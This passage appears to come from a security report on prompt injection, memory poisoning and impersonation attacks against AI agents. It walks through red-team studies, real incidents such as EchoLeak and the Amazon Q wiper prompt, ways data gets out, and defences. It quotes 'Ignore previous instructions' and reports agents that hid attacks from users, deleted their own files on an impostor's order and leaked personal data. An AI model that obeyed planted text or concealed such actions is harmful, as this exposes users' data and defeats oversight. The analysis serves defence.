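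Summaries were even easier to corrupt. Text imitating the end of a log and a final verdict misled the model in 96% of cases. The misled model usually left out or played down the attack without explicitly calling it harmless. An attacker could use this to hide an intrusion from a team that relies on an assistant to summarise its logs.

In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) let 19 models run real commands in isolated containers. The 40 tasks included deploying systems, and the researchers planted instructions in places such as files and terminal output. Attacks succeeded 19.6% of the time on average. The rate was 26.3% for GPT-5 and 12.6% for GPT-5.4. Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate, 3.2%, but only because a spending limit cut its runs short.

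GPT-5 often treated the planted instructions as a required step of the task. It completed the user's task in 94.3% of the attacked runs, so a user who checked only whether the deployment worked would often have missed the attack. Attack success rates depend heavily on the harness. When the researchers repeated successful attacks in Claude Code and Codex, only 22% worked again.

### Removing strangers' text from logs

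AIOpsShield, a defence by Pasquini and colleagues, removes all text that outside users put in the logs, instead of trying to recognise attacks as filters do. Before deployment, it sends a unique marker through every input it can find, records which parts of the logs contain the marker, and builds templates for those entries. When the assistant requests a log, AIOpsShield replaces each user-supplied value with a label, such as "User#12". The same value always gets the same label, so the assistant can still see that one user caused several errors.

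With this defence in place, none of the AIOpsDoom attacks succeeded, and the researchers found no meaningful loss in the agents' ability to solve ordinary incidents. The agents would presumably struggle with a bug caused by, say, an unusual character in a username, but engineers can still read the original logs.

The protection depends on finding every field that a stranger can fill, and some entries may be too irregular for a template. It also covers only text that arrives through the service's public functions, so malicious output from an installed package, which Shah lists as another way into the logs, would still reach the assistant.

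### Cloud roles and temporary credentials

The harm an injected command can do depends on the assistant's permissions. In a cloud account, a role is an identity that an approved person or program can take on for a limited time. On AWS, each role has a trust policy, which defines who may use it, and permissions policies, which define what it may do and to which resources. AWS refuses any action that no policy allows.

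The team assistant's commands would reach AWS like this:

1. The harness proves its own identity and asks to use the deployment role.
2. AWS checks the trust policy and issues a temporary credential made up of a key identifier, a secret key and a session token. By default it lasts an hour.
3. The model requests a command. The harness runs it, and AWS's command-line program signs the request with the secret key.
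4. AWS checks the signature, the expiry time and the role's permissions, then carries out the command.

None of these checks test why the model requested the command, so the assistant is open to the confused-deputy problem. The account's activity records will also list a hijacked command under the deployment role, so it will look like any other deployment.

If an injected instruction makes the assistant post a temporary credential in a public comment, a thief can use it only until it expires. But expiry offers little protection against an attacker who acts through the assistant, because the harness requests a new credential whenever the old one expires.

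### What the deployment role would give an attacker

The right to deploy sounds like a single permission, but a deployment usually needs several. A plausible set for this team would be:

| What the role may do | Why a deployment needs it | What an attacker could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Read logs | To find out why a deployment failed | Collect customer details or passwords that programs have logged by mistake |
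| Read stored settings and secrets | To give the new version its database password | Copy the password and any other secrets the role can read |
| Upload and start new code | To release the new version | Run malicious code inside the live service |
| Change the service's settings | To adjust addresses, capacity and security options | Expose a private service to the internet or turn off encryption |
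| Replace servers, storage and databases | To update the infrastructure | Delete the service and its data |

Permission to deploy code can give more access than the deployment role itself has. The live service has its own role, which can read customer records. Even if the deployment role can't read those records, whoever controls the service's code can read them through the service's role. Any malicious code deployed this way also keeps running after the assistant's credential expires, until someone replaces it.

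If the team also lets the assistant choose which role the service runs under, an attacker could have it select a more powerful one. If the assistant can edit permissions, it could widen its own role or create a lasting credential for the attacker. One of Shah's attacks aimed at this kind of change by reporting a permissions error and advising the assistant to attach a very broad policy to a production role.

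In the team's AWS account, that attack would fail if the deployment role could not edit permissions, because AWS would refuse the command even if the model followed the advice. LogJack's rates therefore measure how often a model attempts a dangerous action, and the permissions determine how many of those attempts succeed.

Deletion is the hardest action to undo. The team can redeploy its code from the repository, but it can recover customer data only from a backup. If the deployment role can also delete backups, one hijacked session could destroy both the data and its backups.

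### The Amazon Q Developer incident

In July 2025, someone put instructions to destroy cloud resources into an official release of the VS Code extension for Amazon Q Developer, Amazon's AI coding assistant. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) explains that the extension's build settings contained a GitHub token with inappropriate permissions. The attacker used the token to add malicious code to the extension's public repository, and an automatic process included the code in version 1.84.0.

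The code contained a prompt for Amazon Q. According to AWSInsider's *Formatting Flaw Foils Attempted Prompt Injection on Amazon Q* (2025), the prompt described the task as cleaning up a system and told the assistant to delete local files, storage buckets, cloud servers and user accounts.

Someone who claimed responsibility told the news site 404 Media that they had submitted a pull request on 13 July and then received administrator credentials. SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with 'wiper' prompt* (2025), which relays that account, dates the release to 17 July and reports more than 964,000 installs of the extension. That figure covers the extension's whole history, so it doesn't show how many people received the malicious version.

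The attack failed because of a syntax error. According to the vulnerability record reproduced in releasealert.dev's *CVE-2025-8217*, the malicious code ran when the extension started, but the error prevented it from successfully calling Amazon Q's separate command-line program. AWS says the code changed no services or customer environments. The company replaced the exposed credentials, removed the code and released version 1.85.0. It published its bulletin on 23 July.

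Shah cites the incident as a sign of the risk of giving AI agents access to cloud infrastructure. It shows that an attacker could get a destructive prompt into an official release. But the prompt never reached the model, so nobody learned whether Amazon Q would have obeyed it. If it had, the damage would have depended on the cloud credentials available on each developer's machine.

The attacker also didn't need prompt injection to get in. In the Cline case, an injected issue title probably led to an unauthorised release, whereas here an ordinary token led to a release that contained the prompt. Removing strangers' text from logs would not have stopped this attack, because the instructions arrived inside software that users had good reason to trust.

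## Email, chat, web pages and stored memory

The attacker in the Amazon Q case needed stolen access to get a prompt into the product, but anyone who knows a person's email address can send text to their inbox. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, chose email for their attack partly for this reason. Emails are also full of facts and requests that people want an assistant to remember or act on, so a planted request doesn't look out of place. A team chat is harder to enter, but guests and other companies' bots can often write there, sometimes under a false name.

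An assistant may read a message without anyone asking it to. Zhang and colleagues distinguish foreground work, which starts when the user sends a request, from background work, which a scheduler starts. OpenClaw, for example, can run at regular intervals to check an inbox and notify its user only if it finds something urgent. If the software team gave its assistant an email address for customer complaints and told it to check the inbox every hour, a stranger's email would be in the prompt within an hour, even at night.

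### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found a way to steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions using their emails and files. They called the attack EchoLeak, and its number in the public catalogue of software flaws is CVE-2025-32711. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, describe how it worked:

1. **Delivery.** The attacker sent an employee an ordinary-looking email. Its instructions seemed to address the human reader, which got them past Microsoft's classifier for prompt injections.
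2. **Retrieval.** The employee later asked Copilot about something at work. Copilot searched for relevant material and put what it found into the prompt, including the attacker's email.
3. **Compliance.** The model followed the email's instructions. It took sensitive details from the rest of the prompt and wrote them into the web address of an image in its answer. It also followed an instruction not to mention the email.
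4. **Exit.** The chat window tried to load the image automatically, which sent the address, and the data in it, towards the attacker's server.

Microsoft had two safeguards against the last step. Copilot removed outside links from its answers, but the filter missed a less common way of writing them. The chat window also blocked images from unapproved sites. However, the approved list included a Microsoft Teams service that fetches pages for previews, and this service would forward requests to any address.

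People call EchoLeak a "zero-click" attack because the employee didn't have to open the email or click a link. The attack ran only when the employee asked Copilot something that led it to retrieve the email, so the attacker could not control the timing.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before the public disclosure on 11 June, so customers did not need to act. It reported no known exploitation. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft rated the severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US government's vulnerability database lists it as 7.5. Reddy and Gujral write that Copilot now strips images and the overlooked kind of link from incoming outside content. This change blocks this route for leaking data but does not make the model better at ignoring instructions in an email.

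*Trust No AI* (2024) describes a prompt injection attack on Copilot that preceded EchoLeak, discovered in February 2024 and fixed that July. A phishing email made Copilot search the user's inbox and hide what it found in a link, which the user had to click. EchoLeak removed the need for the click, and only researchers are known to have used it. Reddy and Gujral also call EchoLeak the first known use of prompt injection to take data from an AI product in real use, which is too broad given the earlier attack.

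### How data gets out

An attacker can steal data through any feature that sends external requests or messages. The attacker only has to get the assistant to include the data in the request's address or the message's text.

| Channel | Where the data is | What sends it |
|---|---|---|
| Link in a reply | The link's address | The user clicks |
| Image in a reply | The image's address | The chat window loads the image |
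| Link posted in a chat | The link's address | The chat service fetches the page to make a preview |
| Web page the assistant visits | The page's address | The assistant, or the service it runs on |
| Email or public comment | The text itself | The assistant sends or posts it |

An attacker can steal data without the user clicking a link in the assistant's reply. The ShadowLeak attack did this through the assistant's own browsing. *Compositional Threat Analysis* explains that a crafted email instructed ChatGPT's Deep Research feature, which the user had connected to Gmail, to find sensitive messages and visit a web address containing the data. The request came from the service's servers, so a company monitoring its employees' browsers and computers might not have detected it. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and a fix followed in early August. There was no known campaign against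 real users.

Product makers can close some of these channels. *Trust No AI* reports that Amazon fixed a similar flaw in Amazon Q for Business by no longer making links clickable, which also makes legitimate links less convenient. A list of approved sites is less inconvenient, but EchoLeak sent data out through a service on the list, much as Guan's attack on Copilot's coding agent sent data out through GitHub. Email is the hardest channel to close when the assistant's job includes sending it.

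### One message, stored as a fact

Most of the attacks described so far end with the session. But many assistants keep notes between sessions, such as the user's preferences and the state of a project. OpenClaw stores its notes in files and loads some of them into every new session. In memory poisoning, a stranger's message gets the assistant to save a false note, which the assistant acts on later. By then the original message is no longer in the prompt, and the note looks like any other.

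*ZoneClaw* (2026) describes an example in OpenClaw. A user asks the agent to read the unread email, update its memory file and report anything new. One email contains a false rule about who should receive copies of messages, and the agent saves the rule to memory. A monitor checks changes to the memory file but allows this one because the rule comes with a plausible explanation about compliance. In a later session, the user asks the agent to write to Sarah, and the agent adds a hidden recipient the attacker chose.

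#### The test with a single email

Zhang and colleagues (July 2026) measured how often a single email can plant a false memory in an agent. They placed a malicious email among harmless ones on a real mail server and had an agent process the inbox. In a new session, they asked the agent an ordinary question that the false memory should affect. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent saved the memory, its visible reply didn't reveal the attack, and its later behaviour changed.

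A language model called MemGhost wrote the emails. The researchers had trained it on a simulated agent, rewarding it when the agent saved the false memory without telling the user. MemGhost then wrote one email for each of 56 new cases, with no feedback from the real target.

| Model | Success in background work | Success in foreground work |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 91.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.5% | 75.0% |
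| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.4% | 71.4% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 78.6% | 21.4% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 75.0% | 42.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.4% | 48.2% |

MiniMax saved the false memory 98.2% of the time. Its foreground figure is low because its reasoning often leaked into the reply, where the user could read it. Zhang and colleagues point out that users may find these attacks harder to notice as agents get better at working quietly.

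Hand-written attacks were far less effective. An email that simply asked the agent to save something and not mention it never succeeded against GPT-5.4 or Sonnet 4.6, although it succeeded 78.6% of the time against Grok in background work. Testing only this kind of email would make GPT-5.4 look safe.

The table probably overstates how often a false memory changes what an agent does, because the researchers kept only the 108 of 200 candidate cases in which a directly inserted memory changed GPT-5.4's behaviour. This selection is less of a problem for the saving step, where GPT-5.4 saved the attacker's memory in 96.4% of background cases. Newer models have since been released, and the study doesn't show how they would do.

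The simplest countermeasure in the study was a sentence in the user's request asking the agent to say what it had checked and done. With GPT-5.4 in OpenClaw, the attack success rate fell from 75.0% to 1.8%, but with Sonnet 4.6 it fell only from 48.2% to 23.2%. An attack counted as successful only if it stayed hidden from the user, and GPT-5.4 still saved the false memory 67.9% of the time. The user would have to read the agent's report, recognise the problem and delete the memory. The researchers tested this only in foreground work, where a user is present to read the reply.

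#### Forcepoint's travel assistant

The security firm Forcepoint published a demonstration of memory poisoning in 2026. In *Beyond Prompt Injection*, Faizan imagines a company assistant that visits a web page of travel advice. A hidden passage on the page names a fake agency as the official provider for emergency bookings. The browsing tool extracts all the page's text, including the hidden passage, which the assistant saves as a fact. A month later, a user with a cancelled flight asks for help, and the assistant recommends the fake agency.

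ITPro's *Trust your AI agents?* presented this as research showing that memory poisoning can trick agents, but the published code contains no language model. One function searches the page for set phrases such as "for future travel tasks" and saves what follows, and another prints the saved text when a question comes in. Faizan calls it a concept, not a full attack. The code explains the idea clearly, but the evidence that memory poisoning works on real models comes from studies like Zhang's.

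The code also includes a defence that adds 25 points for each warning sign in a memory and rejects the memory if the total reaches 50. One warning sign is that no user has confirmed the memory, and another is that it contains a word such as "support", "contact" or "booking". The defence would therefore reject a true and useful note from a web page about whom to contact at an airline.

#### Companies that already do it

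Some businesses have been trying to plant memories in customers' assistants to promote themselves. Microsoft (2026) examined links to AI assistants in 60 days of email traffic and found 50 different prompts from 31 companies that tried to do this. The links were typically behind a "Summarize with AI" button. Clicking it opened the user's assistant with a pre-filled prompt that asked for a summary and told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source.

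The prompt reaches the assistant as the user's own message, so training a model to rank users above web pages does not protect against it. In that respect the button is closer to impersonation than to a planted email. Every case Microsoft found came from a real business, not from criminals or scammers. Microsoft says the effect varied between assistants and over time, but does not say how many of the prompts worked.

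### A forged click in Claude for Chrome

A program on the user's computer can also impersonate the user. In July 2026, the firm Manifold Security described an attack on Claude for Chrome, an extension that lets Claude work in the user's browser. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI agent security* that the extension waits for a click before running any of nine built-in tasks, but doesn't check that a person made it. Another extension could forge the click and have Claude read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar. Manifold rated the flaw high severity, or critical if the user had allowed Claude to act without asking.

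This attack relies on a missing check in ordinary software, and adding the check would fix it. There is no equivalent check for which sentences a model should obey, an important difference between this attack and the three others from the same month that Constantin groups with it as examples of a single flaw in AI agents. The attacker also has to get a malicious extension into the browser first, which is much harder than sending an email.

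### From one assistant to another

One assistant's output often becomes another's input. For example, a salesperson's assistant might summarise a stranger's email and post the summary in the team chat. The team assistant then reads it as a message from a colleague's assistant, with nothing to show that a stranger wrote the original. The summary might leave out a blunt command but keep a false statement, such as a claim that a customer has approved tonight's deployment. Shared notes can pass on false information in the same way.

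A planted message can also tell each assistant to send it on, as in Greshake and colleagues' mail demonstration. If a hijacked assistant passes the message to k others, and each obeys with probability p, the attack keeps growing when

kp > 1.

At the Gray Swan competition's overall success rate of 3%, a message would have to reach 34 assistants each time to keep spreading. But a message that has already worked once is more likely than an average attempt to work again. At least half of the successful attacks on Claude and GPT models worked again on the same model, and at a 50% success rate, reaching three assistants each time is enough. A message could therefore spread much more easily through a company where everyone uses the same assistant than the 3% figure suggests, although the competition did not test spreading.

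There is little direct evidence of attacks through handoffs between agents. Forcepoint lists such handoffs as an attack route under the name PromptSpy. Gibney, in *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run*, says Forcepoint used PromptSpy to manipulate email systems made up of several agents. Gibney's own laboratory test covers only a single summariser, the first step in such a chain.

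### Injected text on the open web

Three groups have searched public web pages for prompt injections. The most systematic count is in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and a colleague, 2026). The researchers searched for 3,963 phrases typical of injections across 1.2 billion addresses in an October 2025 snapshot from Common Crawl, a public web archive. After checking the matches, they confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or about one address in 124,000. Searches with other tools brought the total to 15,387 injections.

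Site operators had placed 78% of these injections on their own sites, often to confuse or keep away the programs that collect web pages for AI companies. The most common wording was a request that the model produce random numbers. Thousands were meant to protect personal information or copyrighted text. Most of the injections were not attempts at theft, and only 13 were meant to extract secrets or a system prompt.

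The researchers then had 13 models summarise pages containing 100 of the injections, each in four formats. The models followed the injected instructions in about 1.6% of 5,200 runs. Small models were the most vulnerable, following them in 8% of runs when they received a page as plain text. Converting a page to plain text removes the formatting that shows a passage is hidden, as the browsing tool does in Faizan's example. The models had no tools and only one task, so these figures don't show what a working assistant would do.

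In April 2026, Google published a search of Common Crawl for known prompt injection phrases. Its Gemini model judged the intent of each match, and people checked the results. Most were pranks, guidance for AI summaries, promotion or attempts to deter AI agents. A few were crude attempts to steal data or delete files. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

Google reports that increase only in relative terms, without the starting number, so it could mean a few dozen more pages or many thousands. Common Crawl also leaves out most social media and pages that require a login.

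Forcepoint searched for prompt injections on live web pages using four phrases, including "Ignore previous instructions". Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes ten of them. One contained complete instructions for making a $5,000 PayPal payment, and another contained a command to delete files. Forcepoint doesn't say how many pages it searched, so its findings don't show how common such text is.

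Sewani concludes that attackers are using prompt injection as a weapon. His ten cases only partly support this. One is a request for a poem about corn, another is an instruction to repeat the word "cows", and a third, which Sewani classes as theft of a key, mentions a "flag", the usual prize in security puzzles. He reports no agent obeying any of them. He also takes the shared wording across sites as a sign of organised tools, but Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of all injections, most of which site owners had placed themselves. People copying a joke or a notice would also produce shared wording.

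More seriously, all three searches looked for stock phrases, and current models are best at resisting attacks that use them. In Zhang and colleagues' test, emails that told the agent to ignore previous instructions never fully succeeded against any of the six models. MemGhost's emails succeeded because they read like ordinary information, so a search for stock phrases would miss them. The searches also could not cover private inboxes, team chats or pages that show the injection only to AI agents. Low counts of crude attacks on public pages are therefore little evidence of how many skilled attackers are at work elsewhere.

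*Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, August 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for injecting prompts into AI agents. The report has no first-hand account of the tools or their victims, so it is weak evidence that anyone is using them successfully. CiteMET, a free ready-made package, is better documented. Microsoft traced some of the promotional buttons to it, and its makers market it to websites as a way to build a "presence in AI memory".

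## Impersonating an operator, a user or a third party

Impersonation works only if the assistant is wrong about who is speaking, whereas a planted email can work without seeming to come from anyone in particular. An assistant in a team chat has little evidence of who is speaking, because it receives only text and whatever labels the chat service and the harness attach. How useful those labels are depends on the form of impersonation.

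| Form | Example in the team chat | Evidence the assistant has |
|---|---|---|
| Copied display name | A guest takes the name of the head of engineering | The name, which anyone can copy, and the account's ID if the harness passes it on |
| Imitated system or developer message | A user's message contains text laid out like the operator's settings | The role label on the whole message |
| Claim to speak for someone absent | A contractor writes that the head of engineering has approved a deployment | The contractor's word, and any record of the approval |
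| Genuine account taken over | A thief writes from the head of engineering's account | The correct name and the correct ID |
| Another assistant's claim | A salesperson's assistant reports that a customer has agreed to some downtime | The other assistant's ID, but not where it got the claim |

Discord, the chat service in the main study of these attacks, lets people change their display names but gives each account a permanent user ID. The ID helps only if the assistant knows which one belongs to its operator.

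The role label is the best evidence of whether an apparent system message is real. According to OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the application sets this label outside the message text, so nothing a user types can change it. Forged role markers still fool some models, as the ChatInject attack on Qwen3-4B showed.

*PolicyGuard* (2026), a proposal for checking that agents follow company policy, includes two test attacks that rely on claims of earlier approval. In one, a simulated customer says that a supervisor has already waived the identity check, and insists if the agent objects. In the other, the customer claims to have settled the matter with the same agent earlier in the session. The agent can check the second claim against its own record of the conversation, but to check the first it needs a record that the supervisor made.

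A stolen account is harder to detect because its name and ID pass every check. The Miasma worm spread between repositories using stolen tokens that GitHub accepted as genuine. The only remaining clues are in the message, such as an unusual request, and a careful attacker can avoid them.

### Agents of Chaos

The most detailed account of impersonation against working assistants is *Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026). They set up six agents with OpenClaw and invited twenty AI researchers to try to break them over two weeks in February 2026. Each agent ran on its own virtual machine and could use Discord, email and an unrestricted shell. It kept notes between sessions and could rewrite any file in its workspace, including its own operating instructions. Four of the agents (Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn) ran on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot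 AI. The other two, Doug and Mira, ran on Claude Opus 4.6. *Agents of Chaos* calls an agent's operator its "owner".

#### The false owner

One researcher repeatedly asked Ash for sensitive information about other people. Ash refused and said that such requests should go to its owner, Chris. The researcher then changed their display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel. Ash noticed that the user ID had not changed and refused again.

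The researcher next opened a new private channel with Ash, still under the name "Chris". In that channel, Ash had no access to the earlier conversation or to its conclusion that this person was suspicious. It relied on the display name and the tone of the messages and did not ask for further proof. It complied with the researcher's orders to shut down the system and delete the files that held its memory, tool settings, character and records of people. The researcher also changed the agent's name and reassigned administrative access.

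Ash may have refused in the first channel only because it recognised someone it had just turned away, not because it checked who they were. The user ID was presumably available in both channels, but in the second Ash had nothing to compare it with.

Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's permanent ID into the agent's standing instructions. That would be easy to do on Discord, but it wouldn't work on services without stable IDs. The ID would also have to be stored where the agent can't edit it. Ash could rewrite its own instructions, so anyone who fooled it once could have had it replace the owner's ID with their own.

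#### A false emergency

Natalie Shapira used the same trick on 19 February, after the two weeks ended. Posing as Chris, she told Ash that a named person was trying to harm him and all Jews. She told it to warn all its contacts and to ask other agents to write about the threat on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

Ash emailed the accusation to its full mailing list and to others. It also tried to post on Moltbook, but couldn't because the site had suspended its account for an unrelated reason. Within minutes, people in the study were asking Shapira about the message. Unlike deleted files, which an owner can restore from a backup, an accusation can't be removed from other people's inboxes.

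#### Rules that an outsider could edit

Another researcher gained influence over Ash without posing as anyone. The researcher suggested that the two of them write a "constitution" for running the Discord server, and Ash saved a link to it in its memory file. The link led to a GitHub page that the researcher could edit at any time.

The researcher then added "holidays" with special rules. On one, Agents' Security Test Day, Ash was supposed to manipulate other agents into shutting down. Ash refused roughly half the time when the researcher reminded it to follow the document. After a refusal, the researcher reworded the rule, sometimes using the reasons Ash had given, and Ash eventually complied every time. It sent Flux manipulative emails. It also removed people from the server, including Shapira, because the document listed them as banned.

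This was also a kind of impersonation, because the outsider's later edits had the standing of rules that Ash had agreed to. The pipeline attacks through CLAUDE.md exploited the same weakness. Ash also shared the link with other agents without prompting from the researcher, which could have extended the outsider's influence to them.

#### Requests that needed no disguise

Outsiders often got what they wanted without impersonating anyone. Doug and Mira carried out most of Shapira's file and shell requests without their owner's involvement. After another researcher complained about a lost message and said he was short of time, Ash gave him a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to him. Jarvis refused a direct request for a Social Security number in an email, but when asked for the whole email, it disclosed the number along with bank and medical details.

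In these cases, an identity check would have helped only if the agent also had a rule about what strangers may ask for. Shapira and colleagues report that the agents couldn't reliably tell their owners from other people and carried out most requests that didn't look harmful, whoever made them.

Ash nevertheless gave great weight to its owner's word. One researcher, upset that Ash had named him in a public post, rejected each remedy it offered until it agreed to leave the server. Ash stood by that agreement for over an hour. Then Chris, its owner, told Ash that the server belonged to it, and Ash stayed. The impersonator in the private channel was exploiting this kind of influence by posing as Chris.

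#### What the agents resisted

The study also describes five cases in which attacks failed. In the first, a researcher sent an agent a fake system broadcast with encoded instructions, an image containing written orders, fake settings to switch off safety rules, and fake tags for special privileges. The agent decoded the broadcast and refused to pass it on. It rejected more than 14 variations of the tags, saying that "fake authority tags don't grant authority".

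Ash refused to send an email with a forged sender address, even when Shapira described it as a harmless exercise. Jarvis had already disclosed the bank details but refused to alter them by editing the mail server's files.

In a harder case, a researcher emailed the two Claude agents, Doug and Mira, from his personal address. He claimed to be their owner, Andy, and said that an impostor had taken over Andy's email and Discord accounts. He asked them to stop listening to the impostor. Both agents refused, and they were right, because nobody had taken over the accounts.

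The agents' reasoning was weaker than their result. They checked the story by messaging Andy on Discord, and he replied that he was still their creator. A thief in control of his account would have given the same answer. Each agent also treated the other's agreement as extra confirmation, though both relied on the same account.

When the researcher offered a photograph or answers to personal questions, Doug replied that accepting them would let the claimant decide what counted as proof. That is a good reason to refuse, but it leaves an owner who really has lost an account with no way to convince the agent. The owner and the agent need to agree on an independent check before anything goes wrong.

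In the fifth case, Shapira asked Doug and Mira separately to move a file. Mira did so, but Doug refused. After reading Mira's summary of the day, Doug warned that Shapira was using the same approach on both of them to find out about their file systems. Mira said it would stop complying with such requests. The researchers found no record of this in Mira's memory files, so the change may not have lasted.

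#### How much the study shows

Shapira and colleagues set out to show that failures exist, which takes only one example, rather than to measure how often they happen. Several researchers tried to impersonate an owner before one succeeded, and the paper doesn't record every failed attempt. Readers therefore can't calculate a success rate from its cases, which include only the attempts the researchers chose to write up.

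The model may also matter. Ash ran on Kimi K2.5, and the paper reports no attempt to repeat the private-channel attack on the two Claude agents. Those agents refused an email from someone posing as Andy, but that isn't a fair comparison because the email came from an address they had no reason to trust and contained a much stranger claim.

The set-up was also more dangerous than OpenClaw's makers recommend. They say its agents aren't meant for several users at once, and that people the owner doesn't trust shouldn't have direct access to channels such as Discord. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't follow this advice, and they also removed the default limits on tools. A private assistant with one user would be much less exposed to a copied name, but the software team's assistant wouldn't be, because it takes orders in a chat with guests and other bots, and a team could easily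 set it up in much the same way.

### Controlled tests of false authority

*Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) comes closest to measuring how often models obey a false claim of authority. Between June and August 2026, its researchers tested 46 models from six companies and got measurements for 45. They put one invented claim of authority, worded like a routine notice from an institution, into each model's stored memory and ran at least 150 trials per condition. A trial counted only if the model made a properly formed tool call.

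With the false notice, OpenAI's o4-mini carried out the action 88 percentage points more often. For o3 the increase was 76.6 points, though the researchers could not find the individual trial records behind that figure. Both are older models. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company removed o4-mini from ChatGPT in February 2026 and scheduled o3's removal for August, with no change for developers who use the models through its programming interface.

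Anthropic's models never carried out the action in more than 2,400 trials with explicit false claims of authority. In another 300 trials on two models, the researchers strengthened the claim in five steps, again without success. These results apply to explicit claims of authority, and the paper reports that a different technique did get past Anthropic's models. Repeating one notice many times also shows how a model responds to that notice, but is weaker evidence of how it would respond to one that an attacker has adapted to the target.

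The researchers note that when nothing in the set-up prohibited the action, a casual request with no claim of authority was enough for every model they tested that way. The agents in Shapira's study similarly listed files for anyone who asked. An attacker has little reason to claim a false title unless the operator has written a rule against the action.

In a hiring experiment reported in *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), a user without the necessary authority asked four models to waive a required qualification for one candidate and shortlist that candidate. The models complied 65% of the time when the prompt didn't say where the request came from. Compliance fell to 6% when the prompt either banned changes to the instructions or made them depend on the user's role, and fell further when the prompt also marked off the request from the other text. The models did fairly well once they had accurate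 information about who was asking, but an impersonator falsifies that information.

#### Models that invent their own identity check

An assistant may correctly say that it can't verify a claim and then accept it a few messages later. *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer* (2026) describes a user who claims to be the model's developer. The model replies that it has no way to check, and the user asks it to write a test that only a developer could pass. The model writes the questions, decides what counts as a good answer, grades the user's replies and declares the user verified.

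Models differed sharply at this stage. A Qwen model welcomed the user back and offered to help with the codebase, while a Mistral model said the answers were consistent with what a developer would know. But many people know how language models work, and the model has no list of its developers to check the user against. Doug refused a test that the claimant had chosen. A test that the model writes itself is no better at identifying the real developer, though it seems more independent.

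The paper distinguishes this false authentication from a real gain in power, since a user whom the model declares verified doesn't get a password or a new tool. The harm comes if the model then uses its existing access on the user's behalf. Ash could do a lot of damage once it accepted the false Chris because it already had a shell and could edit its own files.

#### Rank and requests from other agents

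In *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026), researchers gave two agents different ranks and had one ask the other an unsafe question. Lower-ranked agents were more likely to comply. No agent lied about its rank, so the experiment measured only deference, but it suggests that an attacker could make an agent more likely to comply by claiming a senior position.

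A harmful request may also reach an assistant through another agent. *Operational Reframing and Approval-Framed Delegation in Multi-Agent LLM Safety* (2026) gave four models 30 harmful requests in three versions: the plain request, the request reworded in operational language, and the text a planning agent produced from it. The table gives the share of 90 attempts in which each model complied.

| Model | Plain request | Reworded request | Planning agent's text |
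|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 43.3% | 64.4% | 41.1% |
| Claude | 17.8% | 25.6% | 25.6% |
| Gemini | 8.9% | 23.3% | 27.8% |
| DeepSeek | 35.6% | 50.0% | 41.1% |

The planning agent's text raised compliance clearly for Gemini, slightly for Claude and DeepSeek, and not at all for GPT. Rewording the request did as much or more for every model except Gemini. A handoff between agents may therefore be dangerous mainly because the first agent makes a suspicious request look like ordinary work, not because the second agent defers to the first. GPT-4o mini judged the answers and agreed with human reviewers in 12 of the 14 clear cases they checked, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

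Even a correct ID can mislead an agent. In Shapira's study, Flux saw its earlier Discord messages tagged with its own user ID and took them for messages from a second copy of itself. It started posting its source code publicly so the two could compare it. The confusion lasted about six minutes.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models to do

OpenAI ties an instruction's authority to the message that contains it. A user who types "I am the developer" is still writing a user message, so the instructions that follow have a user's authority. Even a genuine sender can't override the root rules. In an example from the October 2025 version, the model should refuse when a real system message announces a "safety testing mode" and tells it to ignore its safety policies.

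If the origin of an instruction is unclear, the model should ask the user before doing anything that could cause harm. In one example, a user tells the assistant to follow the IT department's instructions on an internal wiki, but an attacker has altered the page to include instructions to turn off two-factor authentication and give outside accounts administrative access. The model should tell the user about these instructions and wait for confirmation. OpenAI's published summary of its August 2026 revision mentions no change to these rules.

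These rules deal well with a user who pretends to be the developer. They help less in a group chat, where messages from a guest and the head of engineering may both arrive under the user role. The role shows that the text came through the chat, but not who wrote it. The operator has to supply that information separately and specify what each person may ask for.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* relies more on judgement. Besides warning about unverified claims to speak for Anthropic, it asks Claude not to undermine "appropriately sanctioned humans" who act as a check on it, for example by telling it to stop. It adds that supporting oversight doesn't mean doing whatever an individual user says, so Claude still has to consider who is asking. The document generally favours judgement over fixed rules, but makes an exception where the lack of a firm commitment would give people an incentive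 to manipulate the model. Claims of identity seem a good candidate for that exception.

### Why caution needs less proof

Suppose a message in the team chat claims to come from the head of engineering, and the assistant can't verify it. If the message says to hold tonight's deployment until morning, the assistant can reasonably comply. If it says to give a new account administrative access, the assistant should refuse until it has proof. The evidence of identity is equally poor in both cases, but wrongly granting access would probably do more harm than wrongly delaying a deployment.

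Let p be the probability that the request is genuine, H the harm from obeying a false request, and B the loss from refusing a genuine one. Obeying has the lower expected cost when pB is greater than (1 − p)H, which is the same as

p > H / (H + B).

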